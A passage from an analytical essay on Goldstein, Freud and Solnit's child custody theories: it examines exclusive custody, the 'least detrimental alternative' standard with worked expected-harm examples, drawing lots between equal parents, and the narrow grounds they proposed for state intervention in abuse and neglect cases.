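| Shared care | 250 | 39 | 16% |
| Living with one parent | 750 | 201 | 27% |

In this example, shared care seems to prevent about two-fifths of the problems, although it has no effect. Researchers can reduce the bias by comparing families with similar levels of conflict, but they cannot measure everything that leads parents to cooperate.

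The favorable studies therefore do little to refute GFS, who had no objection to shared care for parents who want it. A judge can learn much less from these studies about a couple who have spent two years fighting and would share care only under a court order. The studies don't support cutting off one parent either, and by Goldstein's own principle, whoever wants to do that bears the burden of proof.

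### What judges and legislators objected to

Judge Elwyn called Solnit's position a "novel and startling doctrine." He accepted Solnit's observations of the girl as accurate but rejected his remedy. The mother had encouraged a warm relationship between father and daughter, then began to discourage it around the time she married, and the girl now called her father a dirty rat. Another psychiatrist testified that the girl loved her father and had turned against him to please her mother. Elwyn concluded that separated parents are often too bitter for a court to trust either with a power "so susceptible of abuse." He gave the father alternate weekends and a month each summer.

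Solnit inferred from the girl's anxiety that her mother should control the visits, but if the mother's attitude had caused the anxiety, the rule would reward her for it. A parent who knew the rule could cause the distress that justified using it. Strauss and Strauss had warned in their review of the book that adults can manipulate custody rules they know in advance.

The manipulation in the North Dakota case was less obvious. A divorced mother wanted the father to see their two-year-old daughter only in North Dakota, where the mother lived, rather than at his home in Minnesota. After some visits the girl bit and clawed herself and had tantrums. Three experts, one of them the girl's grandfather, testified that week-long stays away from home could do lasting harm. Another said that a court should treat the noncustodial parent as practically nonexistent, which goes further than GFS did. The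 father testified that he saw no such behavior. Chief Justice Erickstad's court upheld a six-week summer visit, noting that the symptoms had passed quickly and were worst after the father had taken the girl to Minnesota without warning. It also required him to spend the first of the six weeks in the mother's town to get reacquainted with his daughter. The court thus considered the experts' concern about separation when setting the terms of the visits, but did not treat it as a reason to forbid them.

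Erickstad refused exclusivity because he thought only the legislature should make such a large change of policy. He also quoted a Wisconsin decision that visits are a right of the child, which the custodial parent must not undermine. GFS claimed to speak for the child too, so the two sides disagreed about who should exercise the child's right when the parents disagree. American Jurisprudence 2d's *Divorce and Separation § 891*, an entry in a legal encyclopedia, cites a 2001 North Dakota decision that takes the same position as Erickstad. FindLaw gives the general American rule that a court should deny a parent visits only in extraordinary and exceptional circumstances.

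Legislators moved in the opposite direction from GFS. Taub reports that by 1982, 23 states had passed joint custody laws and courts were increasingly granting visits to grandparents and stepparents. Some of the pressure for change came from people who thought sole custody already made disputes worse. A submission in the Alaska Legislature's file on a 1981–82 custody bill called such a dispute a "fight to the death," in which the loser becomes a non-person in the raising of the child.

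Giving one parent exclusive control would have raised the stakes of custody disputes. If both parents were equally suitable, GFS wanted the judge to choose either one quickly and finally, so a nearly arbitrary decision could have ended a devoted parent's contact with the child. That risk might persuade some couples to settle, but a parent who had done most of the daily care and expected to win would have less reason to compromise. Sweden may show how such incentives work. A 2006 reform there made conflict between parents a legal ground for sole custody, and the number of custody cases then doubled, to about 7,000 a year. In *Gender discrimination in Swedish family courts*, Ngaosuvan, Hagberg and Sikström (2024) blame the reform for the increase, arguing that it gave parents a motive to magnify their conflicts. They offer no comparison that would rule out other causes, and their paper openly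 sides with fathers. They also say that the idea of a single psychological parent favored mothers in practice.

When Goldstein's daughter pointed out that courts followed the guidelines in termination cases but not in divorces, he said this was perhaps because men made many of the decisions and the parent denied visits was so often the father.

Violence is a better argument for exclusivity than the judges allowed. According to Ngaosuvan and colleagues, a Swedish government agency found criminal convictions for violence in 20 percent of custody disputes in 2021, and unproven accusations in another 44 percent. A mother who has fled a violent man would be safer if she could refuse visits without first proving the danger to a judge. But the rule would give the same power to a violent parent who won custody. A court that can restrict or refuse dangerous visits can protect the child in both situations,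 provided it recognizes the danger.

Forman (2009), a family lawyer, is more sympathetic to GFS than Elwyn was. He thinks they were right to worry about courts staying involved in a family for years by setting and regulating visits, and he knows of no research on how this affects family autonomy. But he thinks GFS's biggest mistake was overlooking how often separated parents hate each other more than they love the child.

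### A stable home without exclusive contact

Exclusivity combines a secure home for the child with the adults' control over all her contact with outsiders, but the law can provide one without the other. Taub points out that the older legal arrangements provided both or neither. An adopted child had a permanent home, and her birth parents had no right to visit. A foster child might see her parents but could be moved at any time. Under open adoption and permanent guardianship, which reformers began to propose around the time of the 1983 conference, a child can have a secure home and still see her parents.

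An open adoption lets the child keep in touch with members of the original family. The early cases were mixed. In 1979 a New York court refused to allow it where the mother had neglected the child, but in 1982 another approved an adoption and gave the child's birth siblings a right to visit. In a Massachusetts case, the birth parents did not oppose adoption by the foster parents and asked only for an open arrangement.

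Permanent guardianship keeps the child's legal tie to the parents. The guardian raises the child and makes the daily decisions, with more security than a foster parent has, and the parents can continue to visit. It suits a child who has settled with an aunt or a long-term foster family but, like many older foster children, does not want to lose her tie to her mother. It is less final than adoption, and some guardians and children will see that as a weakness.

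GFS could have accepted part of this, since an adoptive couple who choose to invite the birth mother every month are exercising the authority that exclusivity gives them. The disagreement begins if the couple change their minds. A court order or an enforceable agreement would let the birth mother insist on the visits, and GFS thought this power would weaken the child's new parents. The evidence on multiple attachments favors keeping up the contact, but the evidence on conflict is a reason to be careful about enforcing it, especially where the adults distrust one another.

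*Rethinking Visitation* would take the separation further by preserving parents' exclusive status while giving visiting rights to both parents and non-parents. A court could then protect a child's tie to a former foster mother without making her a third parent, but more people would have a reason to go to court.

### Three years of hearings for one boy

An English case that ended in 2026 shows why the proposal still has some merit. Doughty (2026), who attended six of the hearings as a legal blogger, describes it in *A family damaged by court proceedings?*. The parents of an eight-year-old boy separated bitterly in 2022, and he went with his mother to live with her parents. Cheerful voicemails from that year show that he was still fond of his father. About three months later, his mother told the father that the boy did not want to see him and that he should move on. The father applied to the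 court in February 2023.

That August, a judge found that the father had been emotionally abusive and threatening toward mother and son, but that contact could be safe. She also found that the mother had increased the boy's fear and that every adult in his home had a very negative view of the father. A welfare report followed six months later. In July 2025 a social worker began weekly supervised sessions in her office. Over 32 sessions the father behaved appropriately, but the boy looked the other way and would not speak to him.

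At the final hearing in the summer of 2026, the judge made no order for the boy, now twelve, to see his father. The parents had agreed to family therapy, and the judge ordered the mother to make him available for it and encourage him to take part. The judge said that the attempts to resolve the conflict had "served to fuel it." The official who represented the boy's interests said the family justice system had failed him, and the boy's own lawyer said his client just wanted it all to stop.

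The case illustrates Goldstein's argument very well. The court could put father and son in the same room but could not make them talk. After at least nine hearings, in a lawsuit that had lasted a quarter of the boy's life, it reached roughly the result that exclusivity would have produced in 2022, when the mother made her decision.

The case also illustrates Elwyn's objection. Exclusivity would have let the mother end a relationship that the boy still valued, and nobody would have examined whether his refusal was his own. The delay may have done as much harm as the coercion. Nearly two years passed between the finding that contact was safe and the first supervised session, and the official thought the therapy should have come at the start. Deciding quickly, as GFS demanded, would have addressed this complaint without giving the mother a veto. Nobody can know whether therapy in 2023 would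 have worked, but the boy's affection for his father was much more recent then.

Other English cases have lasted longer. The Transparency Project (2026), which comments on family court judgments, describes one in which the parents of a seventeen-year-old girl had disputed her arrangements since she was an infant. In another, the judge let a father withdraw after seven years of litigation had failed to restore a meaningful relationship with his son. The judge thought that carrying on might do more harm than good, but he worried that stopping might not serve the boy in the long term (Stowe Family Law, *Tearful father withdraws contact application after 7 year dispute*, 2018).

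Enforcement can even threaten the child's home. Pump Court Chambers' *Re Y (Experts and Alienating Behaviour)* (2026) summarizes a case in which a 2019 assessment concluded that a mother was turning her two children against their father and recommended removing them from her care. A court that follows such advice breaks the child's tie to the parent who provides daily care in order to repair the tie to the other parent. The evidence on separation gives strong reasons to avoid this.

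Courts could keep the right to visit but limit how long they try to enforce it. A judge might allow a year for therapy and supervised meetings, starting at once, and then stop trying if an older child still refuses and nobody has found a safe way to change that. In the boy's case, the year would have ended in early 2024. Some parents would still lose contact because of an ex-partner's hostility, but only after the court had promptly tried to help.

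## The least detrimental alternative as a rule for choosing

By the final hearing in 2026, any order the judge made would have harmed the English boy. More supervised sessions would have prolonged a conflict he wanted to end, and stopping them risked the loss of his father. GFS wrote their standard for decisions like this one.

### The definition

Batt quotes the 1973 definition in full. The least detrimental alternative is the "specific placement and procedure for placement" that gives a child the greatest opportunity for being wanted and for a continuous relationship with "at least one adult who is or will become his psychological parent." The judge must choose according to the child's sense of time and rely only on short-term predictions, because nobody knows enough to make longer ones.

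GFS tell the judge to choose the placement most likely to give the child a lasting tie to an adult who wants the child. Apart from the word "detrimental" in the standard's name, the definition does not mention harm. The harm GFS care about most is the lack of such a tie, so a better school or a bigger house matters only if it affects the tie. The adults' losses do not count. The 1996 edition, which Advokids' *Placement and Permanency Planning* quotes at length, forbids using a child's placement to compensate an adult for "misfortune or injury or injustice," even when the state committed the injustice.

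In the 1996 edition, "placement" includes any decision by a legislature, court or agency that sets up, administers or rearranges a relationship between parent and child, so a custody order at divorce is a placement, just as foster care is. The choice also includes the "procedure" for reaching a home. If one judge sends a child to her aunt after six weeks and another does so after two years, they have chosen different alternatives. According to Batt, GFS wanted courts to decide custody separately from the divorce and the division of property, treat it as an emergency, give it priority over other cases and speed up appeals. GFS based this urgency on the child's sense of time. The 1996 edition describes an absence from the parents of more than two months as intolerable for a child under five.

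The words "is or will become" allow a judge to choose a new family for a child who has no psychological parent. The words "at least one adult" give some support to Goldstein's later complaint that readers wrongly took him to mean only one person.

### Why "detrimental" and not "best"

GFS thought the phrase "best interests" was "grandiose." The 1996 edition says that when a court has to decide where a child will live, she "has already been deprived of her 'best interests.'" Goldstein put it more bluntly in *Interview with Joseph Goldstein*: "There is nothing best once you begin to break up the natural family."

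They also thought that searching for the best home harmed the child by making the child wait. Solnit blamed this on a natural bias: adults sympathize more easily with the quarreling adults than with the child, so they try to work out what is fair between the two sides before they consider the child's needs. The 1996 edition accepts that a court may have to leave a child with "admittedly less than ideal parents" because the alternative is a long delay or a home that is no better.

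Finally, according to Batt, GFS thought courts had overused the phrase "best interests," often to the adults' advantage. They hoped the new wording would remind judges that the child was a victim and that the choices were few and all unsatisfactory.

This is a claim about how words affect judges, and GFS did not test it. A judge who applies the best-interests standard can keep all of these points in mind, and some lawyers have merged the two standards. *Achieving Safe, Permanent Homes for Colorado Children*, a law article, discusses a boy named Josh whose representative had to weigh a legal preference for a biological grandparent against keeping him with his psychological parents. The article interprets the best-interests standard as promoting the least detrimental alternative. If the new wording is so compatible with the old rule, it probably has little effect unless judges also change how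 they decide.

### What a judge may predict

Batt reports that GFS trusted three predictions. The first is that a court can identify an adult who is, or could become, the child's psychological parent. The second is that the adult with whom the child already has a continuing, affectionate tie will suit the child best, and the court should prefer that adult even to someone with greater potential as a parent. The third is that a separation will do more damage if the child is young and the separation is long or of uncertain length. Beyond this, they thought nobody could predict in detail how events would shape a child's personality years later.

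A famous Iowa case, *Painter v. Bannister* (1966), shows how hard it is to keep to these limits. Mark Painter's mother and sister died in a car accident in December 1962. His father, Harold, who was severely depressed, placed Mark with people outside the family and, when that failed, with his mother's parents, the Bannisters. In November 1964 Harold remarried and asked for his son back. The grandparents refused, and he sued. The trial judge gave him custody, but the Iowa Supreme Court kept Mark with the grandparents during the appeal and then reversed the decision, when Mark was seven.

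The court relied heavily on a child psychologist, Glenn Hawks, who had not examined Harold. Hawks testified that if Mark left the Bannisters he would very probably become antisocial, or might instead withdraw from other people in a schizoid or schizophrenic way. This is the kind of forecast that GFS said nobody could make. Goldstein nevertheless approved of the decision. He could defend it with a shorter-term forecast, that a boy who had lost his mother and sister, and then lived apart from his father, would suffer badly if he also lost the grandparents who were raising him. He also objected that the father was asking for an abrupt change with no plan for a transition. But a gradual return would have been a different alternative, with a different procedure, and under GFS's definition the court should have considered it. In 1969 Mark went to visit his father in California, and a court there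 gave the father custody, which the grandparents did not oppose.

Limiting the forecast to the short term can change which option looks least harmful, because the harm of a move comes at once and the benefits of a better home build up slowly. Suppose moving a child does 30 points of harm immediately and the new home is better for her by 4 points a year. After two years she is 22 points worse off than if she had stayed, but after ten years she is 10 points better off. A judge choosing the less harmful option would therefore move her when looking ten years ahead but not when looking two years ahead.

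GFS's best defense is that the judge does not know whether the new home will be 4 points better each year or 4 points worse. If the two are equally likely, the later years cancel out on average, and the judge should decide based on the immediate harm. Mnookin gives some reason to think that judges who look further ahead are often guessing. He argues that a vague standard invites them to decide by intuition, and cites an Iowa appeals court's remark that trial judges often "come away with a gut feeling" that one parent is the better fit. He adds that mental-health professionals still make predictions that research cannot justify.

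This defense fails when the judge knows something about the later years. The Bannisters were in their sixties, so they would be over seventy when Mark turned eighteen. That forecast needs no psychological theory and has some bearing on who can raise a boy to adulthood. A court could weigh distant forecasts by their reliability instead of ignoring them. GFS would probably reply that judges who may consider some long-term predictions will soon consider bad ones, but that is a concern about how judges decide more than about what children need.

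### Why least harm and most welfare give the same answer

Mnookin describes the best-interests standard as a problem in decision theory. The judge lists the possible outcomes of each placement, estimates how likely each one is, gives each a value for the child, and chooses the placement with the highest expected value. Under the least-detrimental rule, the judge instead scores the harm of each outcome, D, from 0 to 100 and chooses the placement with the lowest expected harm. If the child's welfare is defined as 100 − D, expected welfare is 100 minus expected harm, so the placement with the lowest expected harm also has the highest expected welfare. A judge who compares the same options on the same scale will therefore choose the same home under either rule.

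The rules can lead to different choices if "harm" means only a fall from the child's present position. Suppose a child is at 60 on the welfare scale and will stay there if she is not moved. Another home offers an even chance of 90 or 40, which averages 65. A judge who maximizes expected welfare will move her, but one who counts only losses will not, because an even chance of losing 20 points is an expected loss of 10. GFS do not say that they count only losses, although their preference for an existing parent over someone with greater potential often has the same effect.

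On a common scale, the standard can therefore lead to a different decision only through its other features. GFS restrict the judge to available homes, look only a short way ahead, count waiting as a harm, and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to break an existing bond.

### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a four-year-old girl has lived with the same foster parents for two years. The court can return her to her mother, leave her with the foster parents for good, or wait for a psychologist's evaluation. The numbers below are invented, and no court could measure such quantities.

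Returning her does 30 points of harm by separating her from her foster parents. There is also a 0.3 chance that the return will fail and do another 40 points of harm, which adds 12 on average. Staying does 20 points of harm through the loss of her ties to her birth family, and there is a 0.1 chance that the foster home will break down and do another 40, which adds 4 on average. Waiting does 15 points of harm through months of uncertainty, plus an expected 20 from whichever home the judge chooses after the evaluation.

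| Option | Calculation | Expected harm | Welfare (100 − harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to mother | 30 + 0.3 × 40 | 42 | 58 |
| Stay with foster parents | 20 + 0.1 × 40 | 24 | 76 |
| Wait for evaluation | 15 + 20 | 35 | 65 |

She should stay with her foster parents according to both columns. These figures might suit a girl whose mother has rarely visited. If her mother has come every week and the court can arrange a gradual return, the harm from separation might be only 10, because she would be going to someone she knows and could keep seeing her foster parents. The harm from losing her birth ties might be 25, because she has more to lose.

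| Option | Calculation | Expected harm | Welfare (100 − harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to mother | 10 + 0.3 × 40 | 22 | 78 |
| Stay with foster parents | 25 + 0.1 × 40 | 29 | 71 |
| Wait for evaluation | 15 + 20 | 35 | 65 |

Now she should go home. The lower harm from separation would have been enough by itself, since the total harm of returning her would then have been 22, against 24 for staying. In the first version, returning her becomes the better choice if the harm from separation is less than 12. Research on separation shows that the harm varies with how adults handle the move, but a judge cannot determine from it whether the figure for a particular girl is 10 or 14.

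The answer also depends heavily on the chance that the foster home will break down. Attachment researchers report rates between a fifth and two-thirds, which would put the harm of staying between 28 and about 47 in the first version. At the upper end, returning her would be less harmful, at 42, even though the harm of separation is still 30. A judge who assumes that a good foster home will last can therefore choose wrongly even after estimating the harm of separation correctly.

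### What the added conditions change

The restriction to available homes prevents an error that a careful judge would avoid anyway. If a perfect family would do the girl only 5 points of harm, but no such family has come forward, a judge who compares her foster home with that imaginary family will find the foster home inadequate and keep looking. Someone applying the best-interests standard properly would also compare only real options, or would estimate the chance of finding a better family and the drawbacks of searching. GFS's wording is therefore useful mainly as a warning against comparing a real home with an imaginary one.

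The restriction to available options can also do harm if a judge considers only the options the adults have proposed. In the Painter case, the choice seemed to be between an immediate transfer and no transfer. In the girl's case, the second set of numbers depends on the gradual return. If the agency proposes only an abrupt move and the judge doesn't ask for anything else, the court never considers the least harmful plan.

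GFS's treatment of delay makes a larger difference. In the first version of the example, the evaluation lowers the expected harm of the best placement from 24 to 20, so it is worth ordering only if the wait does less than 4 points of harm. GFS thought judges routinely treated the wait as harmless. This criticism is persuasive, although the best-interests standard doesn't forbid a judge to count the harm of waiting.

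Hurry can also harm children. Waters and Noyes point out that GFS's emphasis on the length of separation gives agencies a reason to cut temporary placements short, so children may go home before the household can look after them. In the second version of the example, suppose the mother has not yet found secure housing and the chance of a failed return rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The harm from returning the girl now is then 34, compared with 29 from staying, so staying is again the better choice. If three more months in foster care would let the mother find a home, the least harmful plan may be to wait and keep up the weekly visits. Waiting for a definite purpose like this can be much better for a child than waiting for lawyers to prepare.

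The burden of proof can make a judge choose an option that the judge estimates is worse. Suppose the court will break the girl's tie to her foster parents only if returning her is better by a margin of at least 10 points. In the second version, returning her is better by 7, so she stays, and the court accepts 7 points of expected harm to guard against its own errors.

The margin can be wise if judges tend to underestimate the harm of moving a child, as GFS believed. But if their estimates are right on average, the margin leaves children worse off. The risk that a move will fail cannot justify the margin, because the estimate already includes it as the 0.3 chance of a further loss. Goldstein said that the least intrusive intervention "is usually the least detrimental alternative." A judge can reasonably start with that presumption, but it is no reason to ignore a gradual return that the evidence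 favors.

### Drawing lots

The standard does not always favor one placement. GFS foresaw this for divorces in which both adults are psychological parents and are "equally suitable in terms of the child's most immediate predictable developmental needs." They advised a quick, final and unconditional placement with either one. If the choice between them does not matter, the judge may as well make it by drawing lots.

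A draw between two parents picks the worse one half the time, so on average the child loses half the difference between them. If one home is 4 points better than the other, the child loses 2 points on average. An inquiry that harms the child by 15 points would be worthwhile only if the homes differed by more than 30, even if it always identified the better one. Because GFS compare the parents only on immediate needs, they will treat as equal many pairs of parents who would differ over ten years.

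A draw also keeps the judge's prejudices from affecting the result, and neither parent has to hear that the other is better. Parents who know that a draw is coming have less reason to collect evidence against each other. King Solomon's threat to cut a baby in two is the best-known alternative, but Strauss and Strauss call his case the easy one because only one of the women had a just claim and Solomon had the advantage of surprise. Two devoted parents with lawyers both have good claims and know the rules beforehand.

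But a court must first decide that the parents are equal, and if they disagree about that, it has to hold much of the hearing that the draw was supposed to avoid. A parent who would probably lose on the evidence has a reason to claim equality, since a draw would give them an even chance. The court could shorten the hearing with a crude test, such as asking only whether both parents have looked after the child every day and neither is dangerous, but this would sometimes send a child to a clearly worse home.

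*Divorce Child Custody Disputes* (1987), a paper on the ethics of custody policy, describes the legislator's choice as a dilemma between a discretionary standard that promotes the child's best interests and a rule that assigns custody arbitrarily. It proposes looking for standards that settle disputes automatically without being arbitrary. One such standard is a preference for the parent who has done most of the daily care, like West Virginia's former rule. It can be applied with little argument in many families, and it gives the losing parent a reason related to the child. But when the parents have shared the care evenly, drawing lots is still the quickest way to decide.

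Drawing lots for custody would be much easier to accept if custody were not exclusive and orders were not final. If the losing parent kept regular visits and the court could reopen the order for a serious reason, the child would lose less when the draw went the wrong way.

### Whether people can agree about harm

GFS said that nobody could know what was best for a child, and Mnookin replied that this was also true of what was least detrimental. His *Foreword* (1975), which introduces the journal issue containing his main article on custody, calls both judgments "usually indeterminate and speculative" because predictions are unreliable and people disagree about values.

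GFS had already made the point about prediction and answered it with the short horizon. The point about values is harder for them to answer. The Iowa Supreme Court praised the Bannisters' home as "stable, dependable, conventional, middleclass, middlewest," and thought life with Harold Painter would be romantic, impractical and unstable. He was a freelance writer and a political liberal who read about Zen Buddhism and often changed jobs. The court admitted that Mark would have more freedom of thought and action with Painter. One person may think such a childhood would harm a boy, and another that it would benefit him. They will disagree just as much whether the judge asks which home is less harmful or which is better.

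Mnookin concedes that people agree more readily about what is very bad for a child than about what is best. If one home exposes a child to a substantial risk of serious harm in the near future, especially irreversible harm, and the other does not, a judge can easily choose without a theory of child development. This partly supports GFS's decision to focus on harm. Agreement about serious harm lets a judge reject a dangerous home, but it does not help the judge rank two safe homes, which is the usual problem in a divorce.

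Anne Goldstein used this objection to argue for the rights of natural parents. Elsewhere in the interview, her father in effect answered it by saying that a court has no business deciding how to bring up a child. "There is no one answer," he said, though there may be a right way for each parent. A placement is meant to put the child with someone responsible for making those judgments, including whether and when to tell the child who her father is.

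This reply greatly reduces what the judge has to decide. In the Painter case, the court would have asked which adults had been looking after Mark and whether he could safely lose them, and would not have needed an opinion on Zen Buddhism or steady employment. GFS acknowledged that the narrower question still involved values. Solnit names two value preferences behind the proposal: that the state should intrude on family privacy as little as possible, and that the child's rights should come first once the family no longer functions. Goldstein claimed that officials could apply the resulting principles neutrally, whatever their own views on raising children.

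The reply also explains the advice to pick either of two equal parents. When the number and strength of a child's ties don't favor either adult, a judge can justify choosing one only by relying on some idea of a good childhood. GFS preferred a nearly arbitrary choice to relying on such an idea.

Goldstein's answer does not resolve one dispute about values, namely how much a lasting daily tie should weigh against other things a child can lose. In the example, somebody has to decide whether to count the girl's loss of her birth family as 20 points or 25. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal to grow up among relatives who share her history might say 50, and no observation of the girl at age four would prove that person wrong. GFS settled the question for every child by writing their answer into the definition.

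Goldstein worried about this kind of uniformity in other people's proposals. He called the state "such a gross instrument" that a single doctrine, such as returning every child to its natural parents because of some new study, could cause "a massive error." His own standard carries the same danger. Judges make mistakes in both directions when they have no rule, but they all make the same mistake when they follow the same wrong estimate. If courts put the harm of separation at 30 when a gradual return would do only 10, they will prevent every girl like the one in the second example from returning to a mother who visits her every week.

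## When the state may intervene in a family

An estimate of the harm of separation matters only to a court that has the power to decide where a child will live. In *Before the Best Interests of the Child* (1979), GFS asked when a court should have that power, and they proposed very narrow grounds. Wald (1980) reviewed the book in *Thinking About Public Policy Toward Abuse and Neglect of Children* and wrote that nobody had yet proposed narrower ones. Wald, a Stanford law professor, had drafted his own standards to restrain the state, but he still thought GFS went too far.

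### Two steps

GFS argued that the state must prove one of a short list of grounds for intervention before a court may look for the least detrimental alternative. Until then, according to a sentence Solnit quotes from the book, the interests of a child in a viable family "are merged with those of the other members."

Solnit accepted that the needs of family members differ, so the merger is mainly a rule that the parents speak for the child. A judge has no separate interest of the child's to weigh against their decision. Suppose a six-year-old boy eats badly and watches television most of the time, and a patient aunt with more money would like to raise him. A judge who compared the two homes might prefer the aunt's. GFS would not let the judge compare them, because neither a poor diet nor too much television is a ground for intervention.

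GFS applied the same idea to procedure. Officials would need a reasonable belief that a ground existed before they investigated a family, and could take a child before a hearing only in an emergency that threatened serious bodily injury. The child would usually have no lawyer of her own until the state had proved its case, since choosing her lawyer was part of the parents' authority. This reversed their position in the first book, where they had wanted a lawyer for the child whenever custody was at issue. Wald also understood them to oppose laws that require people to report suspected abuse, which every state had by then.

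Even after the state proved a ground for intervening, it was normally to choose the least intrusive response, and to leave the child at home unless it could offer a less detrimental home.

### The permitted grounds

Some of the grounds have little to do with mistreatment. A court could act when separating parents asked it to decide custody, when a parent asked to give up a child, or when longtime caretakers wanted to keep a child they had raised. In a review named after the book, *Before the Best Interests of the Child*, Besharov (1981) found two more grounds in the book's model statute: a parent's refusal to obey general laws on immunization, schooling and child labor, and a crime committed by the child.

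Four grounds cover what most states called abuse and neglect.

| Ground for intervention | What the state could not act on |
|---|---|
| The parents, or the only or custodial parent, have died or disappeared without arranging care | The absence of a parent in prison or hospital who has left the child with someone |
| A criminal court has convicted a parent of a sexual offense against the child, or acquitted the parent by reason of insanity | Sexual abuse that a criminal court has not yet ruled on, and abuse by relatives, partners or others in the household |
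| A parent has seriously injured the child, has tried to, or has repeatedly failed to prevent such injuries | Beatings that cause only bruises, dirty homes, lack of supervision, poor food or clothing, and emotional harm |
| Parents refuse treatment that doctors agree on, without which the child would die, and which offers a chance of normal growth or "a life worth living" | Refusals that would leave the child blind, paralyzed or without a limb |

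GFS did not use the word "neglect" for any ground. Besharov pointed out that parents who failed to feed or shelter a child could still come under the third ground, but only if the failure was repeated and the child suffered serious bodily injury. The state would therefore have to wait until the child had been injured, unless the parent was deliberately trying to cause the injury, for example by starving the child.

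Goldstein, Freud and Solnit excluded emotional harm as a ground for intervention, although they recognized that emotional disorders seriously threaten a child's development. They thought the concept too imprecise to warn parents or restrain officials. They also doubted that anyone could tell whether the parents had caused a child's problems, or that treatment would work if the parents resented it. These are good reasons not to intervene merely because a child seems withdrawn, but they are much weaker where the parents' conduct is plain. Besharov's examples include children tied to bedposts for days and children locked in closets. A statute could forbid such confinement by name, which would give parents fair warning without requiring anyone to diagnose the child.

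GFS thought that an inquiry into sexual abuse could do more damage than leaving the matter alone, and that experts did not agree on treatment. They therefore relied on the criminal courts, which require a high standard of proof. Wald and Besharov objected that a criminal case takes months, during which an accused parent who posts bail can return home to the child. The child may also have to testify in open court, often under pressure from both parents. Such a long process fits badly with GFS's own demand for quick decisions. Besharov suggested that civil courts could adopt the same strict definitions and high standard of proof without a prosecution.

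The medical ground is the hardest to defend. GFS regarded any choice short of life or death as a preference for "one style of life over another." Their example was *In re Sampson*, in which a New York judge ordered surgery on a fifteen-year-old boy with a large facial growth, against his wishes and his mother's. But Besharov noted that children with congenital glaucoma or cataracts will go blind in the affected eye without surgery. Wald expected at least as much public agreement on the value of eyesight as on the need to protect children from beatings. He added that GFS's own phrase, "a life worth living," is as vague as the statutes they criticized. A court can also order an eye operation without removing the child or supervising the family afterward, so most of GFS's reasons for distrusting the state do not apply.

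### Why GFS distrusted the state

Their main argument is about what a court can do. Solnit quotes the first book's claim that the relationship between parent and child lies beyond the "constructive (though not beyond their destructive) reach" of judges and other officials. A judge can quickly separate a mother and daughter but cannot make the mother enjoy her daughter's company, and officials are not in the home to see whether she does.

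A state that takes charge of children must delegate their care. Solnit said that the commissioner of Connecticut's child welfare department was the legal guardian of more than 3,000 children, and that each of his social workers might be responsible for more than 25 in foster care. GFS concluded that the state was "too crude an instrument" to replace a parent. Besharov disliked most of their proposals but thought nobody would dispute this conclusion.

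The state is a poor parent, but some parents are worse. The argument against intervention is strongest where the state could still act later, because officials can often return to a family they have left alone but may be unable to restore a tie they have broken. Waiting loses this advantage if the child is killed or permanently disabled in the meantime. GFS's grounds for intervention cover death and serious injury, but not a disability that results from refusing treatment.

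Goldstein, Freud and Solnit (GFS) also argued that any intrusion by the state prematurely shakes a young child's belief that her parents are all-powerful. They called the effect on her development "invariably detrimental", even when she stayed at home under supervision. Wald knew of no data supporting this claim. The studies GFS cited mostly concerned children in institutions or separated from their parents. Wald also observed that older children learn from school and television that their parents' authority has limits, and he thought that help with money, day care or housework could make struggling parents more autonomous.

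An invented example shows why this disagreement matters. Suppose serious danger at home would do a child 60 points of harm. Removal prevents all of it but does 30 points of harm, so it is better than doing nothing only if the chance of danger is above one half. Supervision at home prevents half the harm and does 5 points of harm, so it is better than doing nothing if the chance is above one in six, and better than removal if it is below five in six. If supervision also did 30 points of harm, it would never be worthwhile, because it cannot prevent more than 30. GFS treated all intrusion as gravely harmful, and so largely eliminated the option that is best in uncertain cases.

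GFS also wanted legislators to assume that the system would work at its worst, and they described cases in which it had. One white mother lost her young son because her partner and her neighbors were Black. In another case, a social worker removed six children after a twenty-minute visit, without having seen five of them. Over the next four years, those five went through fifteen foster homes and eight institutions. Vague statutes permitted such decisions, and GFS thought specific statutes would stop officials from imposing their own tastes. In *Interview with Joseph Goldstein*, Goldstein described the aim as an effort to "stay the hand of the state."

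Wald agreed that these removals were disgraceful. He thought a statute could have prevented them by requiring proof of a specific harm, a hearing before most removals, and an attempt to help the family at home. He also warned against making policy from the worst cases, because both sides can cite them. GFS themselves described Maria Colwell, an English girl who died because the authorities left her with her mother despite strong evidence of brutality.

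Clearly worded statutes may achieve less than either of them hoped. Goldstein had the impression that German officials applied narrow statutes intrusively, while French officials intervened less than their broad statutes suggested.

### Children the grounds would leave in danger

Wald shared much of the book's pessimism. More than half a million American families were reported for abuse in 1978. Courts and agencies removed over 30,000 children from their homes each year, yet no state had clear rules on when to do so. Wald thought the state should "intervene less, but do it well," and expected that public agencies would never have the money or trained staff to use broad powers properly.

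Wald disagreed with GFS about the children they would exclude, and gave examples from cases he was working on. One child spent every day locked in a room, fed but allowed no contact with anyone. A mentally ill parent left young children alone in a home with broken glass and exposed wires. A mother let her boyfriend sexually abuse her young child. Another kept her two children indoors because she believed kidnappers were coming for them. Wald thought GFS's grounds would cover none of these children until one of them had been seriously injured.

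GFS assumed that intervening would do such children more harm than their parents were doing. Wald replied that children need food, affection and stimulation as well as continuity, and he found no evidence that continuity outweighs everything else. He also argued that the second book conflicts with the first. A parent who locks a child away does not fit the first book's definition of a psychological parent, so it is unclear what tie the state would protect by staying out. This objection is good but incomplete, because the child may still be attached to that parent and be hurt by removal.

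Waiting for a serious injury is also risky, since a child with minor injuries may later suffer a fatal one. In one study that Wald cites, 108 of 248 abused children who returned home from foster care were abused again.

Once a parent had inflicted serious injury or tried to, GFS wanted the court to end that parent's rights every time, because they thought the child could never again feel safe with the parent. Wald described a nine-year-old boy whose mother hit him with a paddle for soiling himself, leaving bruises and a limp. He loved her and did not want to leave. After the court intervened, the family received help, the mother stopped hitting him, and doctors treated the soiling. Under GFS's rules, the state would either have done nothing or, if a judge had called the beating an attempt at serious injury, taken him from his mother for good.

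The rule could also defeat its purpose. Wald predicted that judges would be reluctant to find abuse if they knew the finding would end the parent's rights, and that parents would fight much harder against it. Besharov added that the word "serious" is open to interpretation. The same blow is more serious for a baby than for a teenager, so officials would keep much of the discretion that GFS wanted to remove.

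Bartholet (2015) later raised similar objections to American policies that emphasize parents' right to keep their children and allow intervention only when parents are extremely unfit. She argues that these policies neglect children's need for nurturing care from early infancy.

### Power inside the family

The historian Linda Gordon made a different objection at the 1983 conference. Taub reports that Gordon called family autonomy a myth that had historically masked the oppression of women and children. Gordon also doubted that families had ever been independent of the state.

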